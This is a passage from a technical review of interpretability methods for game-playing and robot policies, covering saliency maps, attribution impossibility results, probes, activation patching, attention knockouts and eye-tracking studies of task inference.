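| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
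| Counts down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Atrey and colleagues call all but one of the four object-saliency correlations insignificant, although their appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three. These p-values mean little because they match a calculation that wrongly treats 1,000 successive moments of play as independent. The size of the correlations is more informative, and even the largest accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

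The saliency maps highlighted the score, which gave a reason to test it, and changing the score did harm the agent. But the maps could not show how much harm each change would do.

The third test was whether Amidar's enemies become more salient as they get closer, as one would expect if the agent had learned to spot nearby threats. Object saliency maps showed little sign of this. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation for perturbation maps either, but according to their appendix, enemies in those maps were more salient when closer during ordinary play. This pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers changed the enemies' positions.

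| Enemy | Ordinary play | Enemy moved by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

Something other than distance may have produced the pattern in ordinary play. For example, enemies might come closest in parts of the maze where the agent's output is sensitive to any disturbance. But the second column is weaker evidence than the first. Judging by the p-values, the sample for the fifth enemy had roughly 140 observations, compared with about 1,000 in ordinary play, so the test could have missed a weak effect.

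### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey and colleagues changed the game's internal state and let the game draw the frames, partly so that the agents would not receive pictures the game could never produce. They also chose this method because people's explanations are about things like tunnels and enemies, and a change in pixels need not change either.

Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it alters more than intended. Teleporting the player, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy. Atrey and colleagues don't consider moving the tunnel fat-hand, because it is still a tunnel afterward. But the player then needs a different angle to hit it, so saliency might change because the agent faces a different decision. Agents with memory pose a further problem, since they may still be acting on what they saw before the change.

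### What an impossibility theorem rules out

Changing the game's state also gives us a precise question, such as what the agent would do if the ball were slightly higher. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of attribution methods can't reliably answer questions of this kind.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Such methods compare the actual input x with a baseline, for example an all-black image or a set of typical inputs. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the output for x and the average output for the baseline:

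Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(baseline)]

A method is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, have both properties.

Suppose three policies depend only on ball height, which is now 0.5, and the baseline height is 0. All three output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current height, so by completeness each has an attribution of 1, even if they respond differently at other heights.

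| Policy's output at ball height x | Attribution | Gradient at 0.5 | If the ball rises slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1 | 2 | Output rises |
| 3x up to 0.4, then 2 − 2x | 1 | −2 | Output falls |
| 2.5x up to 0.4, then constant at 1 | 1 | 0 | Output stays the same |

The attribution correctly gives the difference between a ball at 0.5 and a ball at 0, but it contains no information about what happens between 0.45 and 0.55.

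Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with any number of inputs. Suppose someone wants to use the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds to small changes in one input, such as "it rises" and "it falls". Let the specificity be the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and the sensitivity the probability of correctly rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Then for every possible decision rule,

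specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee a higher total. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near x but receive identical attributions, by adjusting how they behave farther from x. It requires that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes being considered and that the models can represent complicated enough functions, which neural networks can.

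This guarantee concerns the worst case, and trained networks might not have such awkward shapes, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image tests changed single pixels, which are much smaller than the objects that attention statistics describe.

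The theorem does not directly apply to the h-profile, because the z-plus rule breaks linearity. For example, suppose the output is the first input minus the second, and the inputs are 3 and 1. A complete and linear method with a baseline of zero gives them 3 and −1. The z-plus rule ignores the negative contribution, so it gives the first input the whole output of 2 and the second nothing. Plain gradients and blurring also fall outside the theorem, but we still need evidence that any of these methods works. The theorem does apply to statistics that use integrated gradients, such as those Makowski and colleagues computed for navigation models.

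Gradients can answer questions about sufficiently small changes, and linear models pose no difficulty. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend trying many altered inputs and seeing what the model does. They prove how well this works if there is a known limit L on how steeply the output can change. To find out whether changing one input by up to δ ever shifts the output by at least ε, n random trials suffice to detect such a shift with probability

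1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

and they never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, a 5% range for the input and a 1% shift in the output, five trials give a probability of 92%. For ten pixels that vary together, the researchers put the number at roughly 20,000. This is another advantage of working with the game's state, where the ball's height is a single number instead of a pattern of pixels.

### When two inputs move together

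Trying altered inputs helps only if the alterations separate the possible explanations. In the custom Pong game of Beylier and colleagues, an agent can position its own paddle by the original ball or by the opponent's paddle, because the two move together. Suppose its policy is

output = w × ball height + (1 − w) × opponent's height − own height

where a positive output moves the paddle up and w is the weight on the ball. In the table, the agent's own paddle is at 0.5 and the ball is at 0.8.

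| Weight on the ball (w) | Opponent follows the ball (0.8) | Opponent stuck at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30, up | 0.30, up |
| 60% | 0.30, up | 0.06, up |
| 40% | 0.30, up | −0.06, down |
| 0% | 0.30, up | −0.30, down |

In normal play, the four policies always do the same thing and collect the same reward, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching. A gradient saliency map could distinguish them because it measures the effect of each input separately, and here it would recover w.

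Knowing w is still not enough to predict what the agent will do. Policies with 60% and 40% on the ball move in opposite directions when the opponent is stuck at 0.2. If the opponent were stuck at 0.6, all four policies would still move up. The response depends on the particular change and on the rest of the policy, and an attention share includes neither.

Beylier and colleagues' agents attended first to the displayed scores, then to the moving balls, then to the opponent's paddle and only later to their own paddle. Performance improved at about the time of this last shift. The agents may have attended to the opponent's paddle early because they used it to locate the ball, or simply because it was a conspicuous moving object. The attention profile is consistent with both explanations, but freezing the opponent's paddle could help distinguish them.

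Correlated inputs also make it harder to generalize about a kind of agent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) lists three desirable properties for a ranking of inputs by importance. A ranking is faithful if it matches the attributions of the model it describes, stable if it is the same for every trained model, and complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order. (Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem uses "complete" in a different sense.) No ranking can have all three properties if two trained models order some pair of inputs differently.

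Suppose one Pong agent relies more on the ball and another relies more on the opponent's paddle. A complete ranking has to put one of these objects above the other. A stable ranking puts the same object higher for both agents, so it is wrong about one of them.

The theorem therefore matters only where such pairs of agents exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that they must exist when two correlated inputs are interchangeable and the training procedure does not favor either one. They also report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. A ball and a paddle are not interchangeable, because they differ in size and movement, and one may be easier for a network to detect. Guo and colleagues' separately trained Atari agents had closely similar saliency maps. This is some evidence that rankings of game objects are more stable, although it does not settle the order of the ball and the opponent's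 paddle.

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging attributions over many trained models and reporting a tie when two inputs are interchangeable. This is a sensible way to describe what a training procedure tends to produce, but it hides which input a particular agent relies on. If half the agents follow the ball and half follow the opponent, the average is a tie, yet hiding the opponent would disable only the agents that follow it.

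An intervention that separates the two inputs is much more efficient than collecting more data. For a simple linear model, Caraker and colleagues calculate how many observations it takes to find out which of two inputs has the larger effect:

n ≥ (zα + zη)² σ² / (4δ² (1 − ρ)²)

Here 2δ is the difference between the two effects, σ is the amount of noise, the z terms depend on the error rates the researcher will accept, and ρ is the correlation that remains after the intervention. With ρ = 0.996, the value for the ball and the opponent's paddle in Atari Pong, the researcher needs 62,500 times as many observations as with ρ = 0.

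Pong is not a linear model, so this number is only an indication. It does show why changing the game's state may not be enough. If researchers move the ball and let the game continue, the program moves the opponent's paddle to follow it, and the two become correlated again. To prevent this, they have to freeze the paddle, hide it or make it follow something else.

### Background saliency in a robot policy

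The strongest evidence that an attention statistic can predict success comes from a study of a robot policy. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whether such a policy fails more often when its movements depend on irrelevant parts of the scene. The policy was a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

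They first compute an Interventional Significance Score for each part of the image. The policy predicts a movement a* from the original images. Then the researchers lay a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells over the images, blur a random selection of cells and record the new prediction. They repeat this N = 100 times. The score of a location i is the average squared change in the movement over the versions in which i was blurred:

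S(i) = 1 / (N(1 − p)) · Σₖ ‖aₖ − a*‖² (1 − mₖ(i))

where mₖ(i) is 1 if the location stayed sharp in version k and 0 if it was blurred, and p = 0.3 is the probability of staying sharp. On average, each version therefore blurs 70% of the image.

Blurring so much at once inflates the scores of irrelevant regions. Suppose that blurring a cup always changes the movement by 1 and blurring the wall never changes it. The cup's expected score is 1, and the wall's is 0.7 because the cup is also blurred in 70% of the versions in which the wall is. If we added up scores as the h-profile does, the wall would get 41% of the total even though it has no effect on the movement.

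The Nuisance Mass Ratio largely avoids this problem by looking only at the highest scores. Zhang and colleagues divide each image into the robot's arm and gripper, the objects and surfaces the task needs, and everything else, such as walls, shadows and distracting objects. This last group is the "nuisance" region. They take the most salient 10% of the image and calculate what fraction of it is nuisance:

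NMR = (salient area in the nuisance region) / (total salient area)

If 30 of the 100 most salient pixels are on the wall, the ratio is 0.3. In the example above, the cup would still rank ahead of the wall, but with only 100 random versions, the order of closely matched regions will be noisy.

The policy, π₀.₅, was fine-tuned on 18 simulated tasks with 200 demonstrations each. Zhang and colleagues tested it on these tasks and on 23 new ones, 10 of which shared no objects or movements with the training tasks. They ran each task 25 times with each of five random seeds. Across the 205 combinations of task and seed, the Nuisance Mass Ratio and the success rate had a correlation of −0.77, so the policy tended to fail on tasks where the most salient areas were irrelevant.

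### How much does the correlation show?

The researchers tried five cutoffs, from 1% to 20%, and the 10% cutoff gave the strongest correlation. Choosing it exaggerates the correlation somewhat. But they describe the others as only slightly weaker, so the choice of cutoff is unlikely to have produced the result.

The 205 points also contain little more information than 41 points, one per task, because on many tasks all five seeds had the same success rate. With 41 independent points, the 95% confidence interval around −0.77 would run from about −0.87 to −0.61, so the correlation is still substantial.

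A more serious worry is that the points combine familiar and new tasks. The policy succeeded in 59% of trials on familiar tasks and 24% on new ones. If the ratio is higher on new tasks, combining the groups could create a correlation even if the ratio didn't predict success within either group.

The published success rates make it possible to check how much this could explain. Whether a task was familiar has a correlation of about 0.49 with success. Whatever the relationship between familiarity and the Nuisance Mass Ratio, the correlation that remains after removing the difference between the groups must have a size of at least

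√(0.77² − 0.49²) / √(1 − 0.49²) ≈ 0.68

Combining the groups therefore can't explain most of the result.

Task difficulty is a better candidate. The policy never succeeded at three of its training tasks, including fitting a ring onto a peg, yet it removed a USB stick from a computer in 98% of trials without training on anything similar. Success clearly depends on more than familiarity. Tasks that need precise movements may also involve small objects, which occupy few pixels, so more of the top 10% has to fall elsewhere, including on the background. Difficulty would then raise the ratio and lower success even if the background did not affect whether the robot failed.

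Failure might also raise the ratio, because a robot that has missed its target ends up in unusual positions, where its movements may become sensitive to many things.

The ratio also varies by camera. At one moment in a jar-closing task, with noise added to the background, it was 0.09 for the wrist camera, 0.29 for the front camera and 0.35 for the overhead camera, presumably because the wrist camera shows less background. It would help to compare each ratio with the share of the image that is nuisance, since random saliency maps would score higher wherever there is more background.

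The direct test would keep each task the same, change only the background, and check whether success drops more on tasks with a high ratio. Recolouring the bricks in Breakout was a test of this kind that compared agents with different attention profiles. Zhang and colleagues instead compare different tasks, apparently using a single fine-tuned policy. Their correlation may help identify tasks where this policy is likely to fail, but it doesn't show that an overseer choosing between two policies should prefer the one with the lower ratio.

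The ratio also does not measure how strongly the policy depends on the images. A robot that repeats almost the same movements whatever the cameras show could have a low ratio if the tiny effects that the images do have come from the right objects. Zhang and colleagues cite findings that some models of this type follow a similar course even when their visual input is completely masked. Reporting the average size of the scores next to the ratio would reveal such cases.

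### Comparison with attention weights, and the cost

Zhang and colleagues compared their score with two cheaper measures: attention weights, and the size of the numbers representing each image region. They altered the background in 1,000 episodes by changing its texture, warping its shapes or blurring patches of it. If a saliency method is faithful, they argue, its map should change more when the policy's movements change more. For the three kinds of alteration, the correlations between the two changes were:

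| Measure | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional Significance Score | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Attention weights | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Size of the representation | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The new score does best throughout, but the test favours it. The score is built from changes in the policy's movements, and the test measures how well a map follows those same changes. The attention weights come from the last layer of the component that processes the images, before the model has combined the images with the instruction or worked out a movement. Weights from a later component might do better. The test also can't show that a map highlights the right places, because a program that coloured the image according to the predicted movement would produce maps that change whenever the movement does.

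A comparison with task success would be more useful. Zhang and colleagues report that correlation only for their own score, so a ratio based on attention weights might predict failure just as well with almost no computation.

The score is slow to compute. One map takes 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long as an ordinary prediction, which takes 0.079 seconds. The robot needs a new prediction every 0.4 seconds, so the method can't monitor it during operation. Mapping all 25 predictions in a ten-second recording would take about 130 seconds, though the researchers save time by skipping some moments and interpolating between them.

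With the same amount of network computation, not counting the computation needed for simulation, the policy could complete about 65 more trials with altered backgrounds. Those trials would directly measure the weakness that the ratio is supposed to predict. The maps are more useful when altered trials are impractical, as with recordings from a real robot, or when nobody knows which part of the scene to alter. With real recordings, however, the simulator no longer provides the nuisance regions, and mistakes in marking them affect the ratio.

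## Can an agent track something that its attention maps do not show?

An agent can track an object that gets little or no saliency, just as people can keep track of things they are not looking at. This can happen in three ways. The object may have left the agent's view and remain only in the agent's memory. The agent may get the same information from two sources, so that hiding either one changes little. And where researchers use attention weights instead of saliency, later layers may change the information so much that the weights no longer reflect what matters.

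The comparison with human covert attention is imperfect, because an agent doesn't direct its saliency map anywhere. Researchers can also read and change the numbers inside a network and watch what the agent does next, whereas psychologists have to infer covert attention from behaviour such as reaction times.

### Memory of things out of view

The clearest case of tracking through memory is an agent that cannot see. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to move through simulated copies of real houses to a given point, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start. At each step, the agent receives seven numbers: three coordinates for the goal, three for its own position, and its heading. It has a memory but no camera or touch sensor. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop.

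These agents reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts, in houses that were new to them. Without memory, they almost always failed. When Wijmans and colleagues limited the trained agents' memory to the most recent steps, performance improved as the limit was raised to about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average. Agents trained from the start with a limit of 256 steps also did worse than those with no limit, which suggests that the shorter memory did not hurt performance only because the agents were unused to it.

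A saliency map of the current input can only divide the score among the seven numbers, none of which describes a wall. The walls therefore get no saliency, even if the agent's route depends on them. Likewise, if an agent has a camera, objects that have left its view get no saliency. Researchers could trace gradients back through earlier steps, which might show that a collision 300 steps ago still affects the current action. That would show when the information arrived, but not what the agent's memory now holds about the wall.

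To find out what a blind agent's memory holds, Wijmans and colleagues let one agent reach its target, then copied its final memory into a second blind agent they had trained to start with such memories. The second agent made the same trip with a route efficiency of 85.0%, against 62.9% for the first. Route efficiency compares the shortest path with the path taken and counts failures as zero. Second agents with an empty memory scored about 72%, so the copied memory accounted for only 13 points of the gain. That is still substantial, and memories from an untrained network that had followed the same path gave no benefit. The copied memory was equally useful for the return trip, and the second agent cut out the first one's detours, so the memory can't be just a list of moves to repeat.

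### Two sources for the same information

Redundancy can hide an object that is in full view. Suppose an agent moves its paddle up if either the ball or the opponent's paddle is high. Each cue is 1 when the object is high and 0 when a researcher hides it:

output = max(ball cue, opponent cue)

| What the researcher hides | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | – |
| The ball | 1 | 0 |
| The opponent's paddle | 1 | 0 |
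| Both | 0 | 1 |

If an agent depends entirely on a pair of objects but needs to see only one of them, a map made by hiding one object at a time gives both a saliency of zero. Hiding two objects at a time would reveal the dependence, but ten objects already make 45 pairs. Methods that hide many random regions at once, such as RISE, should catch some of these cases.

When two cues in a game match, an agent can't necessarily use one if the other disappears. The Pong agents of Delfosse and colleagues failed when the opponent became invisible, even though the ball was still visible.

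A robot policy provides a real example of redundancy. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) covered the robot's gripper in the camera images of π₀.₅ and measured its success on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. In the group of tasks about handling different objects, the policy succeeded in 95.6% of trials with normal images, 97.4% when a black shape covered the gripper, and 3.2% when background colour filled the same area. The black shape presumably still showed where the gripper was, so the policy could do without its normal appearance. Testing only the black shape would have suggested that the policy does not need to see the gripper.

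### Finding an estimate inside the network

A more direct approach is to look for the agent's estimate inside the network. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. A linear probe computes a score for each possible answer k,

lₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of activity values and wₖ is a list of learned weights, and it picks the answer with the highest score.

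With a linear probe, Wijmans and colleagues could tell with 98% accuracy from a blind agent's memory whether its last action had ended in a collision. They also trained a larger network to draw a floor plan from the memory, limited to places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The drawn and real plans overlapped by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained agent. Some of this accuracy came from what the drawing network had learned about houses in general. If an agent had followed one wall, for example, the network often added a parallel wall to make a corridor.

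A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. Suppose a memory contains the ball's height b and the score s, and the policy computes

output = 3b + 0 × s

A probe could read the score perfectly from a network even if changing the stored score would never change the agent's actions. Networks may carry a lot of unused information like this, because training does little to remove information that doesn't hurt performance.

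A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of maps in the memories of agents with a depth camera. These agents may not need a map, because they can see the obstacles, or they may store one in a form the drawing network could not decode.

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change it. In *activation patching*, they run the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a frame with the ball high and a frame with the ball low. They then run the low-ball frame again, but replace the activity of one layer with its activity from the high-ball run. If the paddle now moves up, that layer carries information about the ball's height and the rest of the network acts on it. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, write the effect of patching layer ℓ as

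effect(ℓ) = M(patched run) − M(corrupted run)

where M is any number computed from the output. The "corrupted" run is the one that receives the transplant, here the low-ball frame.

### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that takes a picture of a maze as input and chooses moves towards a piece of cheese. They found an internal estimate of the cheese's location and changed it. About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. The researchers looked through these channels and found 11 that had high values wherever the cheese was.

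They then replaced the activity of these 11 channels with activity from a different maze and checked the most likely action at a junction where the agent had to choose between two routes. Across 200 mazes, the action changed 40% of the time if the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and 11% of the time if it was in the same place. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's location, so the difference of 29 percentage points is the better measure of how much the location matters. The action was unlikely to change in every maze, because two cheese locations often lie in the same direction from the junction.

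Changing a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers in that layer, was often enough to send the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured this by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct path to the new location, which would be 0.2 if the agent chose randomly among its five actions. On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, it was 0.647 after changing one channel and 0.695 after changing all 11. These are probabilities per step, not the share of runs in which the agent arrived. At 0.695 per step, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is below 3%.

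Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than any of these edits, which suggests that other parts of the network also carry the cheese's location. Redundancy can therefore mislead researchers whether they look inside a network or mask its input. If they disabled the 11 channels and the agent still found the cheese, they could not conclude that the channels do nothing.

The maze network recomputes the cheese's location from every image, so this is evidence that an internal estimate drives its behaviour, but not that the estimate lasts when the cheese is out of sight.

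### Plans for boxes that have not moved

A Sokoban agent's memory keeps changing even when the picture does not. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent whose memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid.

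They trained linear probes on the numbers in the agent's memory for a single square. Some probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and others predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Both predictions could also be "never", which made five possible answers. A probe has only 160 weights, so it is unlikely to be computing the agent's route by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that received the raw board instead of the memory.

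Over the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues then made the agent wait five steps before its first move, which gave its memory 15 extra rounds of computation. The board did not change during the wait, but the predictions of what the agent would later do became more accurate. A saliency map might also change during the wait, but it could not show the plan, because it gives only an amount for each square and the plan includes a direction for each square, even empty ones.

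To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They edited the memory g at selected squares by adding a probe's weights for the answer they wanted:

g′ = g + wₖ

They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

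| What the edit redirects | Memory layer | Probe's weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets of random weights. With only two routes, almost anything that disrupts the short one may send the agent down the other. The most convincing result is therefore for boxes in the third layer, where random edits almost never worked and the probe's weights worked in four levels out of five. Here an input-based attention statistic could measure how much each box matters, but it would not show where the agent is going to push it.

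### Attention weights and what happens after them

Attention weights can miss even more than saliency maps, because they describe a single step in the network. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.9 to the ball and 0.1 to the opponent's paddle, and the two kinds of information stay in separate entries of the weighted average, (0.9b, 0.1p). If the next layer multiplies the first entry by 0.2 and the second by 10, the result is

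0.18b + 1.0p

The paddle now has more than five times the ball's influence, with a ninth of its weight.

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights do not explain a text classifier's output, partly because very different weights could often produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that weights altered separately for each example may not be ones a trained model would produce.

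In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) tried to make attention weights more trustworthy by forcing all visual information through them. Their Atari agent turns each frame into a grid of 27 by 20 positions. The part that chooses actions receives only four weighted averages of this grid, each with its own weights, so a position with almost no weight in any of them contributes almost nothing at that moment.

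They checked this in two ways. First, they set every weight below 10% of the largest one to zero, and the agent's scores in four games stayed about the same. Second, they compared the weights with saliency maps made by the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues. In an example from Ms. Pac-Man, the saliency for the choice of action matched one set of weights, and the saliency for the value estimate matched another set that followed paths further ahead. This match is encouraging, but a few examples can't show how often the weights and saliency maps agree.

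Even in this agent, the attention weights don't show everything it tracks. The layers before the attention step have their own memory, so the information at one position may include what was on the screen earlier. The agent also uses what Mott and colleagues call tripwires. In Space Invaders, it put high weight on spots on either side of its ship and moved away when a bullet crossed one. A statistic that adds up the weights inside the bullet's outline would miss this strategy until the bullet reached one of those spots. Eye-tracking researchers face a similar problem when people track several dots by looking at the space between them.

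An experiment on robot policies shows that behaviour can change while the share of attention on an object hardly does. Each layer k of a transformer adds an update Δhₖ to the hidden state, the list of numbers from which the policy eventually computes a movement. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, noticed that hiding the task object affected the hidden state less in the last layers than in the middle ones. In the final third of the layers, they therefore replaced each update with a running average:

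mₖ = β mₖ₋₁ + (1 − β) Δhₖ

If the average so far pushes the hidden state by 4 units in a direction related to a cup, and the next layer's own update is 0, then with β = 0.5 the network still adds 2 units. Zhao and colleagues set β from the robot's recent motion, and it is larger during steady movement.

This raised success by an average of 4.0 percentage points across four combinations of policy and benchmark, without retraining. A method that removes image regions classed as distracting based on attention weights gained only about 0.6 points on the same four combinations.

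Zhao and colleagues compared the attention weights for one of these combinations, π₀.₅ on a harder version of LIBERO, where success rose from 48.2% to 50.1%. The share of attention weight on the task object barely changed in any layer they examined. But hiding the object now changed the hidden state in a late layer by 8.7% instead of 5.6%, and a larger share of the gradient saliency fell on the object. So the change appeared in gradient saliency but not in the attention weights. It might also have appeared in perturbation scores that measure changes in the robot's movement, such as those used in the Nuisance Mass Ratio, which also cover the layers after the attention step.

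Gradient saliency was still a poor predictor of where the robot would improve. The share of saliency on the task object rose in all five groups of tasks, but success rose clearly only in the group where the researchers had changed the target or the goal, from 6.8% to 18.8%. In three of the other groups, success fell slightly.

### Blocking the pathways of a robot policy

Researchers can also test attention with an attention knockout, in which they set the attention weights from one group of positions to another to zero and run the robot again. Shi and colleagues did this with π₀.₅, which first processes the camera images and the instruction together and then generates a movement at separate action positions. The table shows its success rates on four groups of LIBERO tasks, each measured over 200 trials.

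| Attention blocked | Long tasks | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| From action to images | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| From action to instruction | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Between images and instruction | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| Between images and instruction, and from action to instruction | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |

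The Goal column suggests that the instruction reaches π₀.₅'s action positions through the image positions, after earlier layers have mixed instruction and image information. Shi and colleagues instead conclude that the model generates movements mainly from visual information, which limits the role of language. The ten Goal tasks share one scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know which task to do. Blocking attention from the action positions to the instruction did no harm, but blocking the exchange between images and instruction cut success to about 11%, roughly what a robot would achieve by always doing the same one of the ten tasks. An attention statistic for the instruction's words would miss this route through the image positions because of the kind of mixing that Bastings and Filippova warned about.

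Knockouts can be hard to interpret. On the long tasks, blocking the exchange between images and instruction reduced success to zero, but blocking attention from action to instruction as well raised it to 71.5%. The instruction positions, cut off from the images, may have passed misleading information to the action positions. A policy can therefore fail after a knockout either because it has lost information it needed or because the remaining pathways carry misleading information. Shi and colleagues present knockouts as a test of which pathways are necessary, and leave activation patching for later work.

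OpenVLA, another robot policy, behaved almost the opposite way. Blocking attention from its action positions to the text reduced success to zero in all four groups, while blocking attention to the images left success between 1% and 44%. On the long tasks, its strongest attention to the image fell on the robot or a task object at 96% of steps, compared with 63% for π₀.₅. Losing the images harmed π₀.₅'s performance more in all four groups, the opposite of what one would expect from these percentages.

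Wulff and Cangelosi used activation patching to study how instructions affect π₀.₅ and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. They changed the instructions for 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations, for example by using synonyms, swapping "left" and "right" or naming an object that was not there. Their M is the error of the predicted movement compared with the demonstration. In GR00T N1.7, reversing directions changed the network's internal activity comparatively little but had some of the largest effects on this error, so a small internal change can greatly affect behaviour. Because M always compares the prediction with the original demonstration, the results show that the words influence the movement, but not that the policy interprets them correctly.

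Patching needs a separate run for every layer, so researchers often estimate its effect from a gradient instead:

effect(ℓ) ≈ (clean activity − corrupted activity) · ∇M

For GR00T N1.7, these estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the effects of real patching. For π₀.₅, the correlation was 0.089, and in several layers the estimate for reversed directions was close to zero when the real effect was large. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activity, the same assumption that makes gradient saliency unreliable for large changes to an input. For π₀.₅, these estimates therefore cannot replace patching the layers one by one.

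## Can a goal be identified from a pattern of attention?

An agent may track an object to reach it, avoid it or use it to find something else, so we can know what an agent tracks without knowing its goal. Eye-tracking researchers have a similar problem when they give people a task, record where those people look, and try to work out the task from the recording alone. They can at least check their answers, because they set the task.

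### Seven questions about a painting

The classic experiment is by the Soviet psychologist Alfred Yarbus, whose book on eye movements appeared in English in 1967. He recorded one viewer looking at Ilya Repin's painting *They Did Not Expect Him*, in which a revolutionary returns to his family from exile. The viewer saw the painting seven times, for three minutes each time, a day or two apart. The first time, Yarbus gave no particular question. In four of the other viewings, he asked about the family's material circumstances, the people's ages, what the family had been doing before the visitor came in, or how long he had been away. In the remaining two, he asked the viewer to remember the clothes or the positions of the people and objects. Kardan et al. (2015) describe the viewer looking mostly at faces when asked about ages, and more widely over the objects when asked about the family's circumstances.

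A task can change where a person looks, but the task can be inferred from gaze only if different tasks produce different patterns and each task's pattern is similar across people. Data from a single viewer can't show that similarity.

In 2012, Greene, Liu and Wolfe tested whether a person's task could be identified from their eye movements. Participants looked at photographs for 10 seconds each while doing one of four tasks: memorising the picture, working out the decade it came from, or judging how well the people in it knew each other or how wealthy they were (Borji, Lennartz and Pomplun, 2015). Greene and colleagues then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to name the task. It was right 25.9% of the time, according to *Convolutional neural networks can decode eye movement data* (Cole, Kuntzelman and colleagues, 2021), while guessing would be right 25% of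 the time. The classifier could identify the photograph and the viewer better than chance, so the recordings were not simply too noisy. Human judges who saw the paths of the eyes also failed to identify the task, although Bahle, Mills and Dodd (2017) later reported that observers can deduce a task from eye movements.

Borji and Itti's *Defending Yarbus* (2014) reanalysed the same recordings and identified the task 34.12% of the time. They also recorded 21 new people looking at 15 scenes, including Repin's painting, with Yarbus's seven questions as the tasks, and identified the task 24.21% of the time, compared with 14.29% by chance. Both results are too far above chance to be luck, but the classifier was still wrong about two times in three on the old recordings and three times in four on the new ones.

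The methods explain much of the difference. Greene and colleagues mainly used totals and averages, such as the number of fixations, their mean length and the share of the picture they covered. Borji and Itti added the positions of the first five fixations and a map of where fixations were densest, and used different algorithms. *Predicting an observer's task using multi-fixation pattern analysis* describes another reanalysis, which used more powerful algorithms and, according to Cole and colleagues, reached an accuracy of 37.9%. Haji-Abolhassani and Clark reached 59.64% with a model of how gaze moves between clusters of fixations.

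The recordings therefore did contain information about the task, and the 2012 failure came from how the researchers analyzed them. The highest figure still calls for some caution, because each new team knew what had already failed on these recordings and may have chosen a method that partly fits quirks of the data.

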